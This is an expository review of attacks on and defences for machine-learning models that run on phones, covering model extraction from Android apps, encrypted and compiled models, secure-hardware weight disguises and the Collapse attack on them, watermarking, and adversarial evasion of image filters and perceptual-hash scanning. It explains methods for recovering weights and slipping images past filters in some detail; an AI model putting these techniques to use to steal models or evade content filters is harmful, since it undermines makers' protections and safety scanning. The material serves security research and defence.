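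The researchers started with 427,471 free apps and found 2,207 that seemed to offer on-device machine learning. One person installed and inspected these and removed the apps that crashed, had garbled code or didn't offer a relevant service, leaving 1,511. DeMistify got correct results from 1,250 of them (82.73%), meaning that the answers matched those the app gave in normal use. The rate would be lower for apps straight from the store, because apps that didn't work had already been removed from this sample.

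DeMistify's success varied with the kind of protection. It succeeded with 38 of the 85 apps that encrypted their models, 940 of the 1,025 that used unusual formats, and 274 of the 401 with plain models. An unusual format can stop someone from opening the model file, but DeMistify never reads that file. It relies on the app's own code, which can read the format. Many of the failures were unrelated to secrecy. Some came from gaps in the analysis software, and in two cases the researchers had no suitable input, such as a heart recording.

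A successful attack with DeMistify gives the attacker unlimited use of a model but not its weights or architecture, although DeMistify is often cited as evidence of model theft. Unlimited use makes attacks that rely on querying the model much easier. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this on an app that estimates whether a person is smiling. They collected the app's answers on face pictures, trained surrogate models on them, and altered other pictures to fool the surrogates. The alterations also fooled the original model 11% of the time when the surrogate was trained on 3,000 pictures and 42% of the time when it was trained on 24,000.

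### Rates from the laboratory and from real apps

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review of attacks and defences by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), lists some higher success rates. REDLC, which rebuilds models that a compiler has turned into instructions for a particular chip, recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy. REOM converted 92.6% of 244 model files from real apps into a form that allows gradient calculations. A side-channel attack that timed the operations on a phone's graphics chip identified architectures with 100% accuracy, or 97.2% when the names of the operations were disguised. A method that trains surrogate models from an app's answers averaged 66.6% across ten real apps.

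These percentages measure different things. The 99% refers to rebuilding well-known models that the attacker already has in compiled form. The 66.6% is the rate at which altered inputs fooled the apps, not the share of models copied or the accuracy of the copies. None of the figures is the probability that an attacker who picks an app from a store will get its model.

Nayan and colleagues tested how well such attacks work outside the laboratories that invented them. If an attack's code was public, two graduate students had up to a week to reproduce the published results with it. Of the 25 attacks in their list, ten had public code and eight of these worked. Of the 14 side-channel attacks, three had public code and two of these worked. Most of the attacks couldn't be tested because their code wasn't public, which is a reason for caution about the claims but doesn't show that they are false.

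The students then picked ten encrypted models at random from real apps and tried to read them from memory with the tool that Sun and colleagues had used. They didn't recover any complete, usable models. Some apps wouldn't work with the tool, some never ran the model, and some required a local phone number or bank account. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended.

This result is closer to the earlier study's than it seems. If each attempt had a 22% chance of success, the rate Sun and colleagues achieved over all 82 apps, ten attempts would all fail about 8% of the time. Ten failures would be very surprising, however, if the chance were 62% or 66%.

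The side-channel and query attacks did no better on real models. One side-channel program reproduced its published results but couldn't process the log files from real models, and another supported only four outdated architectures. A query-attack program made copies with 92% to 94% accuracy under the conditions of its original paper, but couldn't load any of the eight real models in the right format. These failures were mostly caused by file formats and old software. An expert with enough time could fix many of them, but would have to repeat the work for other models.

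Even an extracted file may be of little use because, as Nayan and colleagues note, the attacker has to know what the model's inputs and outputs mean. A model might take 40 numbers and return three, and the file may not explain what any of them mean. The attacker then has to study the app's code or hope that the model does a familiar task in a familiar format. But Sun and colleagues judged that over 81% of the apps they studied contained models that anyone could use directly, mostly because the models took ordinary pictures or video. A filter for pictures is closer to these easy cases, because people already know what it is for and its output is usually one or two scores.

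### Bulk extraction and the determined attacker

Much of the apparent disagreement about how often extraction works disappears when bulk extraction is separated from attacks on one chosen model. In bulk extraction, a program goes through thousands of apps and takes whatever models it can get, so failing on a particular app doesn't matter. In a targeted attack, a person or team keeps trying to get one model until they succeed or give up.

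Nayan and colleagues judge ordinary encryption "highly effective" against bulk extraction, and the effort needed to extract encrypted models supports this. A program can copy a readable model out of a package automatically. With encrypted models, Sun and colleagues needed up to an hour for each easy one and several hours for each hard one, much of it spent registering accounts, finding the right feature and checking the results by hand. At two hours each, their 866 apps would take one person about 43 working weeks. Encryption is a small burden for the maker by comparison. Nayan and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds to decrypt a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 phone.

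DeMistify weakens this conclusion a little. It prepares an attack on one app in about a minute of computing, and it worked on nearly half of the apps with encrypted models. But it only lets the attacker use the models, not copy them, and a person still had to install the apps and check each one beforehand.

Encryption protects a model much less against a determined attacker. If an app requires a local bank account, that stops a student who has 81 other apps to test, but not a resident of the country who wants this particular model. A determined attacker can also spend weeks writing software for an unusual format, and has to succeed only once. A given model's chance of staying secret therefore depends mostly on who wants it and how much work they are willing to do, so a success rate of 22% across many apps doesn't mean that this chance is 78%.

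Valuable models may have better protection, and Huang and colleagues stress that reaching a model on a phone differs from recovering a complete, reusable one. These are good reasons not to expect every secret model to leak quickly. Still, determined people have extracted models made by very capable companies, including Apple's photo-matching function NeuralHash and the nude-image detector in Google's SafetyCore.

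It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models. The models that Sun and colleagues extracted ranged from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes, and most dealt with faces or documents. A language model can take up several gigabytes, which makes its file hard to hide, as Google found with Chrome. Many language models are also adapted from public ones, so an attacker can compare the two. Huang and colleagues describe an attack, ArrowMatch, that recovers the disguised weights of a partly hardware-protected language model by matching them against the weights of the public model it was adapted from.

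Sun and colleagues notified 12 companies whose apps had exposed models, and five replied. One was waiting for hardware that could encrypt its models securely. Another had found no suitable way to make reuse harder. It assumed that malicious users might eventually obtain some of the model's data, but not in a form they could use in practice.

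## Encryption, secure hardware and obfuscation: can weights be hidden from the device's owner?

Encrypting a model file doesn't protect the decrypted copy held in memory while the model runs. Makers who want more protection have to change how the device gets the key, what the decrypted copy looks like, or where the device runs the model. The least demanding option is to handle the keys more carefully, and the most demanding is to run the model inside secure hardware, which is still too slow for a large language model.

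### Keeping the key out of the app

Some developers have shipped the decryption key in the same package as the encrypted model. Samsung and Apple offer systems that avoid this mistake.

Samsung's *Securing ML models* describes a chain of keys. The developer's encryption tool creates a random root key for each model, uses it to derive the key that encrypts the model file, and encrypts the root key too. To decrypt the root key, a phone needs another key, which Samsung's server sends only after attestation, a signed proof that the phone is running approved software. The phone keeps that key in TrustZone, the TEE on Arm processors, and can use it only while running trusted firmware. The encrypted file also lists the apps that may use the model, and the phone rejects the file if anyone has altered the list.

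Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* says a developer can safely put the encrypted file on a public server. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that only the keys should have to stay secret. But the model doesn't run in TrustZone. When an app loads it, the program in TrustZone gives the decryption key to a system service outside TrustZone, which decrypts the model and passes it to the graphics chip (GPU) or another accelerator. The service clears its memory afterwards, but Samsung warns that the model can remain in the GPU's memory for some time. The promise in Samsung's *Machine Learning and Neural Model encryption* that the phone never stores the unencrypted model can therefore only refer to permanent storage.

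Apple's system is simpler for developers. They add one setting, and Xcode encrypts the model when it builds the app (Apple, *Encrypting a Model in Your App*). Apple keeps the key on its server (Securing, *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*). The phone fetches the key when the app loads the model, rather than when the user installs the app (forum thread, *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*). It then decrypts the model into memory (Packt, *Encrypting Core ML models*).

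Both systems hide the weights from someone who only searches the app package. Beyond that, the weights are only as safe as the operating system, which normally stops the owner of an unmodified phone from reading the memory of a system service or another app. Someone who gets around those restrictions could probably find the model. Samsung also concedes that any app on the approved list can query the model and so attack it as a black box.

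### Turning the model into program code

A maker can also ship a model as machine code instead of a recognisable model file. Deep-learning compilers such as TVM and GLOW turn the layers into code that lacks the labelled list of operations a model file contains.

To reverse this, an attacker has to work out which operation each function performs, find its settings, and rebuild the network with its weights. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) automated most of this work, partly by having the language model GPT-4o read the decompiled code. Neural networks are easier to analyse than most programs in one respect. An ordinary program may run different instructions for different inputs, so an analyst has to find inputs that reach every part of it. The networks in this study perform the same operations every time, so an analyst can observe the whole computation with a single meaningless input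 of the right shape. The arithmetic also helps reveal the settings. For example, a layer that averages 7 by 7 squares of numbers repeatedly multiplies by 1/49, or about 0.0204.

The researchers tested NeuroDeX on 96 compiled programs made from 12 common models. It recovered nearly identical models from the 88 programs whose weights were ordinary decimal numbers. It correctly identified 99.2% of the operations in the TVM programs and 97.6% in the GLOW programs. After the researchers fixed the remaining errors, the recovered models gave the same answers as the originals.

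The other eight programs were quantised, with their weights rounded to integers to save space. The recovered models matched these programs' top answer only 72% of the time. Turning the integers back into ordinary weights requires scale factors, which the compiler can combine with other multiplications. NeuroDeX has to estimate the missing factors by training on the program's answers.

Makers often quantise models for phones, so the 72% figure is probably more relevant, although eight programs are a small sample. Compilation also protects less than it used to. An earlier tool, BTD, needed separate training for each compiler version. When Li and colleagues retrained BTD without the test examples, it identified only 5% of the operations in one compiled model, compared with 90% for NeuroDeX. Newer language models are better at analysing code than GPT-4o, so an attacker could probably do better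 today.

### The whole model in secure hardware

If the whole model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the device's owner cannot find readable weights by searching ordinary memory. The owner can still query the model, and side channels may remain. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this by citing HyperTheft, an attack that steals weights from TEE-protected models. Even so, running the model in a TEE protects the weights much better than encrypting the file.

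It is most realistic for small models. The models that Sun and colleagues extracted from apps were at most 20 megabytes, and a filter that returns one or two scores can be similarly small.

Language models are too large for TEEs such as TrustZone and Intel's SGX, which have little protected memory and compute far more slowly than the accelerators that normally run these models. A model with 3 billion weights does roughly 3 billion multiplications for every token it produces, and normally has to read all its weights each time, which is about 750 megabytes even in Apple's compressed form. If the protected memory can't hold all the weights, the TEE has to load them piece by piece for every token.

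Early designs such as DarkneTZ put part of the model in the TEE and left the rest outside without disguising it, so only the part inside was protected. Designers would therefore like to keep the weights in the TEE and run the heavy computation outside, but in a language model most of the heavy computation is multiplication by the weights.

A layer's input, X, is a matrix, or table of numbers, with one row for each token. The layer multiplies X by its matrix of weights, W, to get XW. Such multiplications use the weights and account for much of the computing. The model also compares tokens with each other, which can take a lot of computing but involves no weights of its own. The remaining operations, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, take little computing, but protecting them alone would hide almost nothing the maker cares about.

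### Splitting the work

Recent designs keep the cheap operations in the TEE and send the multiplications to the GPU or another accelerator, with the weights in disguise:

1. The TEE turns W into a disguised matrix, O(W), and releases it with the input X.
2. The untrusted processor computes X·O(W) and returns the result.
3. The TEE undoes the effect of the disguise, which gives it XW, and continues with the next operation.

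This is only worthwhile if steps 1 and 3 take much less work than computing XW directly.

A very safe disguise would be to add a random number to every weight. If R is a matrix of such numbers, the untrusted processor receives W + R, from which it can learn very little about W. It returns

X(W + R) = XW + XR

and the TEE subtracts XR. But R is as large as W, so computing XR takes as many multiplications as computing XW. In BERT, an older language model, many weight matrices have 768 rows and 768 columns. The TEE would need 589,824 multiplications per token to compute XW itself, and exactly as many to remove the mask. A design called ShadowNet reduces the burden by letting the GPU do some of the work on the mask, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker information about the mask.

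Designers have therefore turned to disguises with a simpler structure. Zhou and colleagues find four basic types in the published schemes. The work in this table is for one token and a matrix of BERT's size:

| Disguise | What the TEE does to W | How it recovers XW | Work to recover XW | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting columns | Shuffles the columns | Puts the results back in order | No arithmetic | Every column, in the wrong place |
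| Scaling columns | Multiplies each column by its own factor | Divides each result by that factor | 768 divisions | The direction of every column |
| Sparse mask | Changes a few entries | Subtracts the effect of those changes | One multiplication per changed entry | All the other entries |
| Low-rank mask | Adds a mixture of a few hidden vectors to every column | Subtracts the effect of those vectors | 3,072 multiplications for two vectors | The part of each column at right angles to the hidden vectors |

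All four contain far fewer random numbers than the dense mask R, so they take little compute but also hide less.

### How the columns give themselves away

A two-column matrix is enough to show the problem. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X = (2, 1) by a matrix W with columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). The first output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and the second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so XW = (4, 7).

The TEE disguises the matrix by swapping its columns, doubling (3, 1) and halving (1, 2), which gives the columns (6, 2) and (0.5, 1). The untrusted processor computes 2 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 14 and 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The TEE divides 14 by 2 and 2 by 0.5, which gives 7 and 4, and swaps them to get the correct answer, (4, 7). The untrusted processor never receives the original matrix.

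But shuffling and scaling can't change a column's direction. If we draw the columns as arrows, (6, 2) points in the same direction as (3, 1) and is twice as long, and (0.5, 1) points in the same direction as (1, 2).

This matters mainly because the attacker often has a public model to compare the directions with. Many companies start from one and fine-tune it on their own data, which usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the public model's columns are (1, 1.9) and (3.1, 1). The attacker can compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles. The disguised column (6, 2) has a similarity of more than 0.999 with (3.1, 1) but only 0.72 with (1, 1.9), so it must be the second column. The same comparison identifies (0.5, 1) as the first.

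The attacker still doesn't know the original lengths, but the public model gives a good estimate. Shortening (6, 2) to the length of (3.1, 1) produces about (3.09, 1.03), compared with the true (3, 1). The direction is exact and the length is 3% off. A little further training can correct much of the remaining error.

Real columns are easier to match than these. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so the right match stands out.

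Both masks change the directions of the weight matrix's columns, but not by enough to hide the weights. NNSplitter, which uses a sparse mask, alters about 0.002% of the weights, or about 12 entries in a matrix of BERT's size, so most columns barely turn. A low-rank mask alters nearly every entry, but only along a few directions. If the columns were points in a room and the mask moved each one up or down by a random distance, their heights would be useless, but each point would still be above the same spot on the floor. In a BERT matrix, a mask made from two hidden vectors spoils 2 dimensions and leaves 766 untouched. The attacker must first identify the spoiled dimensions, which can be done by comparing several disguised versions of the same weights.

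### Breaking the combined disguise

Schemes and attacks have followed each other quickly. The 2025 paper that presented the ArrowMatch attack on shuffled and scaled columns also proposed ArrowCloak, a defence that added a low-rank mask. In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues published an attack on ArrowCloak and several other schemes.

They first proved that every efficient combination of the four disguises has the form

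O(W) = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling of the columns and Π a permutation. Repeating or reordering the steps only produces another disguise of this form. If an attack works on the general form, adding further layers of the same four disguises won't stop it.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker owns the device and can record everything that passes between the TEE and the other processors, but can't break into the TEE or use side channels. The attacker also knows which public model the maker started from, and has labelled examples, which they can collect by querying the model, amounting to at most 1% of the original training data. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the TEE changes the disguise regularly, so the attacker has seen several disguised versions of the same weights. Only three of the seven published schemes they list do this, including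 LoRO and ArrowCloak, while TSQP keeps one fixed disguise.

In the attack, called Collapse, the attacker first works out which columns in different versions correspond. Suppose the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions whose low-rank masks use two hidden vectors each. If both groups come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 columns together contain only 36 independent directions: 32 from the weights and 4 from the masks. If the groups have no column in common, there are 64. By swapping columns in and out and counting again, the attacker can match them all. Four matched versions are then enough to isolate the low-rank masks and subtract them. Next, the attacker matches the columns with those of the public model, estimates their lengths and substitutes the public values for entries that look out of place. Finally, the attacker trains the resulting model on the small set of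 examples.

The researchers tested Collapse on BERT-Base, the image model ViT-Base, and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The models had to classify pictures, judge the sentiment of film reviews or decide how two sentences were related. The averages over ten combinations of model and task were:

| What the attacker starts from | Accuracy after training on the small data set |
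|---|---|
| The public model alone | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak, used as they are | 41.0% |
| Weights recovered from LoRO (low-rank mask) | 90.6% |
| Weights recovered from TSQP (scaling) | 90.5% |
| Weights recovered from ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Weights recovered from all four disguises combined | 90.0% |
| The original weights, without any disguise | 91.1% |

The disguises protected against an attacker who used the disguised weights as they were, because those weights were a worse starting point than the public model. They gave almost no protection against Collapse, which recovered models about one percentage point less accurate than models trained from the original weights.

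In these laboratory tests, the researchers applied the published disguises to their own models and did not attack a commercial product. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run. The tasks involve choosing among a few fixed answers, so the table doesn't show how well a recovered model would write text. The largest model tested had half as many weights as Apple's smaller model.

The most important assumption is probably the public model. If a company trains its own model from scratch and never publishes a related one, the attacker can't make the comparison in the final step. Gemini Nano 4 would be more exposed to this kind of comparison if, as Android Authority reports, it is based on the public Gemma 4 models, and if its weights are still similar to theirs. However, nothing suggests that Google protects Gemini Nano 4 with a split of this kind.

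Zhou and colleagues also conclude that changing the keys more often can make the weights easier to recover. Each new key disguises the same weights differently, which gives the attacker another version to compare. With an ordinary cipher, by contrast, frequent changes limit the damage if an attacker learns one key.

### A fifth disguise, and what it costs

Zhou and colleagues then propose a disguise that mixes columns. In the small example, the TEE could replace (1, 2) and (3, 1) with their sum, (4, 3), and with the first plus twice the second, (7, 4). Neither new column points in the same direction as an original one. For the same input, (2, 1), the untrusted processor returns 11 and 18, and the TEE recovers the correct answer by calculating 2 × 11 − 18 = 4 and 18 − 11 = 7. The full scheme also mixes the rows and disguises the input.

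On average, Collapse then reached only 62.2%, about the same as an attacker without access to the disguised weights. But on one sentiment task with the smaller Qwen model, it reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% for an attacker starting from the public model alone.

Zhou and colleagues say they do not claim that the new scheme is secure in general. They tested it only against Collapse, an attack they had designed for the older disguises, and left attacks designed for the new one to future work. Earlier schemes also looked secure until someone designed an attack for them, so the new scheme's success against an old attack is weak evidence that it is secure.

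Even without an attack, the split is slow. In the researchers' prototype, one of BERT's 12 blocks took about 0.9 seconds with either ArrowCloak or the new scheme. The GPU's multiplications took only 5 or 6 milliseconds of that, and nearly all the rest went on disguising weights, moving data and recovering results. The prototype ran Python in the TEE, and an optimised version would surely be faster, but it would have to be far faster to be useful in a phone.

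### Accelerators with their own secure mode

The weights need a disguise only because the fast processor is outside the TEE. Some newer GPUs, including NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, support confidential computing, which extends hardware isolation to the GPU. A device with such a chip could decrypt the weights inside the protected area and multiply them there at full speed, leaving the owner without the disguised matrices that Collapse needs. In a system like Samsung's, it could also extend protection from the key to the accelerator that receives the decrypted model.

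Zhou and colleagues note that many ordinary devices still lack this feature, which requires suitable firmware as well as hardware. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, similarly expect that secure GPUs may eventually solve the practical problems of TEEs. Few mobile apps so far use TEEs to protect models. The device's owner could still query the model, though, and hiding the weights does not by itself prevent evasion.

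### A different model on each phone

If a maker can't hide the weights from a phone's owner, it can give each phone a slightly different model to try to make those weights less useful against other people.

In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 with a system called VeilNN. It inserts extra neurons whose effects cancel out, slightly changes the weights, and adds, splits or merges layers. The extra neurons and rearranged layers make the models look different, but only the changed weights alter their decisions.

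At the recommended strength, 49% of the attacks prepared on one device failed on others, though an attacker who can try several altered pictures will often have a better than even chance of success. The models' results on ordinary pictures differed from the original model's by 3.3% on average. Retraining the model separately for each device takes much more computation and stopped 30% to 44% of attacks, depending on how strongly the attacker altered the pictures, compared with 35% to 57% for VeilNN.

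An attacker who had the original model, from which VeilNN made all the variants, succeeded 80% of the time. The maker can keep the original off people's phones, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone with several variants might reconstruct it by statistical analysis. They rearrange the layers partly to make this harder. They tested the method on image classifiers with standard datasets, so it is uncertain how well it would work for a filter that millions of people use.

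### Proving theft afterwards

A watermark helps a maker prove that someone has stolen a model. The maker builds in a secret response to certain inputs. For example, a small square in the corner of a picture might always produce a particular wrong answer. If a competitor's app responds the same way, it probably contains the stolen model. The maker can check this with ordinary queries, even if the competitor has encrypted the file.

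Many app developers don't know how to add a watermark, so Huang and colleagues built THEMIS to let app stores do it for them. Models in the usual Android format can't be trained further, so THEMIS takes the model out of the app, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates new values for some of the weights and puts it back. This worked for 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%). If the developer has encrypted the model, THEMIS first has to recover it from memory, as a thief would. The researchers want to restrict the tool to authorised app stores.

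Watermarks are most useful against someone who sells or publishes a stolen model. They do little to stop people from evading a filter, because someone can study the weights at home without releasing an app that the maker could check. A watermark of this kind is also a deliberate error, so anyone who discovered the secret pattern in a filter might be able to use it to change the filter's decision.

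## What an attacker gains from seeing the weights

Extracting a model helps an attacker only if the weights make the classifier easier to fool. Measuring the value of secrecy therefore requires comparing an attacker who has read the weights with one who can only give the classifier images and observe how it responds.

### The cost of not knowing the weights

Suppose the filter that hides pictures of dogs computes its score z as a weighted sum of its 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the weights can get the terrier past the filter by lowering every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raising every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers z by 0.00001, and together they lower it by about 1.5.

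An attacker who doesn't know the weights could raise or lower each input by 0.01 at random. About half of the changes then push z up and the other half push it down, so they almost cancel out. The net change in z is typically 0.00001 × √150,528, or about 0.004, which is 388 times smaller than the 1.5 possible with the weights. Repeating the attempt doesn't help, because z would have to drop by 1.4 for the terrier, about 360 times the typical change.

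An attacker who can't see the weights can still calculate them if the filter reveals its exact score p. They submit a black picture, in which all inputs are 0, and then a picture in which only one input is 1. For each picture they calculate z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the difference in z is the weight of that input. Recovering the whole model requires one such picture for every input, plus the black one, which takes 150,529 queries. That is about 25 minutes at 100 queries a second on a phone they own, but about 150 days on a server that allows 1,000 queries a day.

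They can also stop early if they accept a more visible change. Instead of testing single inputs, they test random patterns that cover the whole picture, and then combine the patterns according to how much each one moved the score. Doubling the size of the final change reduces the number of queries to a quarter:

| Typical change per input | Queries needed | Own phone, 100 a second | Server, 1,000 a day |
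|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, weights known | None | No time | No time |
| 0.01 | 150,529 | 25 minutes | 150 days |
| 0.02 | About 37,600 | 6 minutes | 38 days |
| 0.05 | About 6,000 | 1 minute | 6 days |
| 0.1 | About 1,500 | 15 seconds | 36 hours |

A change of 0.1 makes a picture look grainy, but people can still see what it shows.

An attacker needs only the signs of this filter's weights, and can find them even if the app doesn't reveal the score, only whether it has hidden a picture. The attacker can blend a dog picture with a cat picture until the result lies almost exactly on the threshold, which takes about 15 queries, and then change one input at a time. Whether the app hides or shows the changed picture reveals the sign of that input's weight.

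Real networks differ from this example. The gradient changes with the picture, so an attacker has to measure it repeatedly, and one round of measurements doesn't reveal the weights. Many models on phones also use rounded numbers, so a tiny change in one input may not affect the score at all. Other differences help the attacker. Neighbouring pixels tend to matter together, so the attacker can test a much smaller number of coarse patterns instead of individual pixels. Networks trained for similar tasks also tend to make similar mistakes, so an attack built with a public model's gradients may work on a secret model without any queries to it.

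### Image matching: black-box access was enough

Secrecy about the internals of perceptual hashes made little difference. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested five hash functions, including Facebook's PDQ, that a client-side scanning system could use to compare people's pictures with a list of illegal ones. In place of illegal pictures, they used 100,000 ordinary photos from ImageNet, a public research collection, and tried to alter 1,000 of them so that the system would no longer recognise them. They repeated this ten times with different photos. An attack succeeded if the altered photo's hash was too far from the original's for the system to declare a match. All 10,000 attempts succeeded against four of the functions, and all but one succeeded against the fifth.

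The attacker in this test could compute as many hashes as they liked but did not know how the function worked. An on-device hash function gives the device's owner this kind of access, and Jain and colleagues give Apple's NeuralHash, which was already accessible in iOS, as an example. The attacker learns more than in the yes-or-no version of the dog filter, because they can see from each new hash how far the last change moved the picture from the original.

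Jain and colleagues also measured how much full knowledge would have helped the attacker. For the central step of one function, they proved the minimum size of a successful change. The black-box attack worked on all 1,000 pictures they tried, and in 96% of cases the change was at most twice that minimum. In those cases, knowing the formula could at best have halved the change. Two white-box attacks that aimed for the minimum worked on only 98.4% and 62.2% of the pictures, probably because the ideal change would sometimes have made a pixel brighter than white or darker than black.

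Without seeing the weights, the attacker needed more queries. A typical picture took hundreds of thousands of hash computations. At 100 a second, 200,000 computations take about half an hour, but on a server that allows 1,000 a day, they would take more than six months.

The operator could respond by matching pictures more loosely, but this would cause many false alarms. WhatsApp users shared about 4.5 billion pictures a day in 2017. Jain and colleagues estimate that even the strictest settings they tested would have wrongly flagged at least a million of these a day, and the loosest between 660 million and 3.3 billion. Even with the loosest settings, the attack needed only imperceptible changes for 73% to 100% of the pictures attacked, depending on the function. They also doubt that using a secret set of image features would help, since an attacker doesn't need to know the features.

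Dolhansky and Ferrer had earlier recommended keeping perceptual hash algorithms secret. They studied collisions, in which the attacker must produce a particular hash rather than just move away from one. Secrecy may help more against collisions than against evasion, the only attack Jain and colleagues tested. Their results also don't carry over directly to neural networks, because the functions they tested are much simpler and therefore closer to the dog filter.

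### Neural networks: real gradients and borrowed ones

Knowing the weights made much more difference in a test of neural networks by Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*. They chose nine image classifiers in the usual Android format, which recognised things such as birds, skin cancer and plant diseases. One attacker computed gradients from a rebuilt copy of the classifier itself. The other used a similar public model after training it further on suitable pictures. The researchers then showed the altered pictures to the original classifier and counted how often it gave a wrong answer:

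| Size of the change (the paper's measure) | Gradients from the classifier itself | Gradients from a similar public model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% to 90%, median 42% | 0% to 4%, median 1% |
| 0.1 | 15% to 96%, median 54% | 0% to 20%, median 3% |
| 1.0 | 96% to 100%, median 100% | 2% to 41%, median 13% |

According to the abstract, access to gradients raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 89% with changes a hundred times smaller. Those figures come from a single classifier and compare large changes made without gradients to small changes made with them. When the changes were equally large, the attack fooled that classifier about 10% of the time without gradients and more than 99% of the time with them. At the smallest size, however, four of the nine classifiers resisted at least 97% of the attacks that used their gradients.

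The advantage was also large when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. At the largest size, attacks using the classifier's own gradients succeeded 72% to 100% of the time, while those using the public model's gradients succeeded at most 11% of the time. For a filter that only hides or shows a picture, causing a particular wrong answer is the same as causing any wrong answer, because there is only one.

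The table probably overstates the value of the weights to someone who owns the phone. The attacker with the public model never used the original classifier's answers to improve the pictures, whereas Jain and colleagues did this with hashes. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared full knowledge with a fairly low-effort guess, and a patient black-box attacker could do better than that guess.

### Models with public relatives

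An attacker can get better gradients from a public model if the secret model was adapted from it. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, looked for adapted models in Android apps by comparing the layers and weights of the apps' models with those of published models. After excluding apps that used only Google's standard models for faces, barcodes and text, they found an adapted public model in 53 of the remaining 114 apps.

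For each of the 53 apps, the researchers trained the public model to distinguish one kind of picture from others, for example one traffic sign from the rest. They used that model to compute altered pictures, then tried them on the app. The pictures fooled 38 of the apps (72%). *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) had earlier used similar public models to fool all ten apps it attacked.

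The researchers fooled 72% of the apps, but the success rate for individual pictures can be much lower. In laboratory tests with three flower classifiers and 50 pictures for each attack, alterations computed on the unmodified public model worked 4% to 14% of the time. Using the specially trained model raised this to 12% to 36%, and training it on the kind of flower that the classifier most often confused with the target raised it to 20% to 44%. On a traffic-sign classifier, the three methods worked 34%, 72% and 78% of the time, respectively.

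The 15 apps that withstood the attack didn't necessarily have better protection. For some, the list of labels was missing, so the researchers couldn't choose a target. For others, the researchers didn't have enough training pictures, for instance of prostate cancer.

Huang and Chen had to read the model in each app to identify the public model it was related to, so encryption would have made this step harder. An attacker could still guess, because developers favour a few public models. Of the 56 adapted models that Huang and Chen found, 24 came from the first two versions of MobileNet, a family of image models designed for phones. A developer who adapts a popular public model and hides the result therefore keeps only part of its behaviour secret.

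### Copying a model through its answers

If no suitable related model exists, an attacker can try to make one from the secret model's answers. The 150,529-query attack on the dog filter follows a method from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr and colleagues. They treated each score as an equation with the weights as unknowns. By solving these equations, they copied simple models from online services run by Amazon and BigML, which returned precise scores with their answers.

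Networks with several layers are harder to copy because their equations aren't linear. Many consist of neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero when it is negative. As the input changes gradually, the network's output bends slightly wherever a neuron switches on or off. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these bends to work out the weights in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They used about 3 million queries to make a nearly perfect copy of a network with 100,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits.

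One attack recovers a network's weights from its precise output scores. Later researchers showed that an attacker can also recover weights from only the network's final answers, and argued that the work grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that this isn't always true. A single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, because the attacker needs to see it switch, and such switches become exponentially harder to observe in deeper networks. They proposed recovering some of the missing weights indirectly, from later layers.

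Progress since then has been fast, but on small networks. In August 2026, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reported that a new method for the slowest step made the attack several orders of magnitude faster. The tests used simple networks and LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network from the 1990s with about 60,000 weights. In September, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addressed the case where the attacker doesn't know the architecture, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) did the same for convolutional networks, which many image classifiers use.

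Image models on phones often have millions of weights, so copying them exactly from their answers alone is not yet practical. Someone who owns the phone can get the exact weights more easily by reading them from memory. A rough copy is often enough to fool a model, though. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Cao and colleagues, who recorded the answers of Android apps, trained surrogate models on them, and then fooled the apps with inputs altered to fool the surrogates.

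### Why hiding only the gradient fails

A maker might leave the weights readable but try to stop people from calculating a useful gradient. This can make a model look much safer than it is.

For example, suppose the dog filter rounds every input to the nearest tenth before it computes z. A tiny change in one input now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it fails. But the attacker can leave the rounding out of the gradient calculation and shift every input by 0.01 as before. About one input in ten then crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by 0.1. On average, z still changes by about 1.5, the same as without rounding.

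In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences whose inventors claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, for instance by replacing the step that obscured the gradients with a smooth approximation. One warning sign they described is a black-box attack that works better than a white-box attack. An attacker with full knowledge can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this suggests that the white-box test was badly designed.

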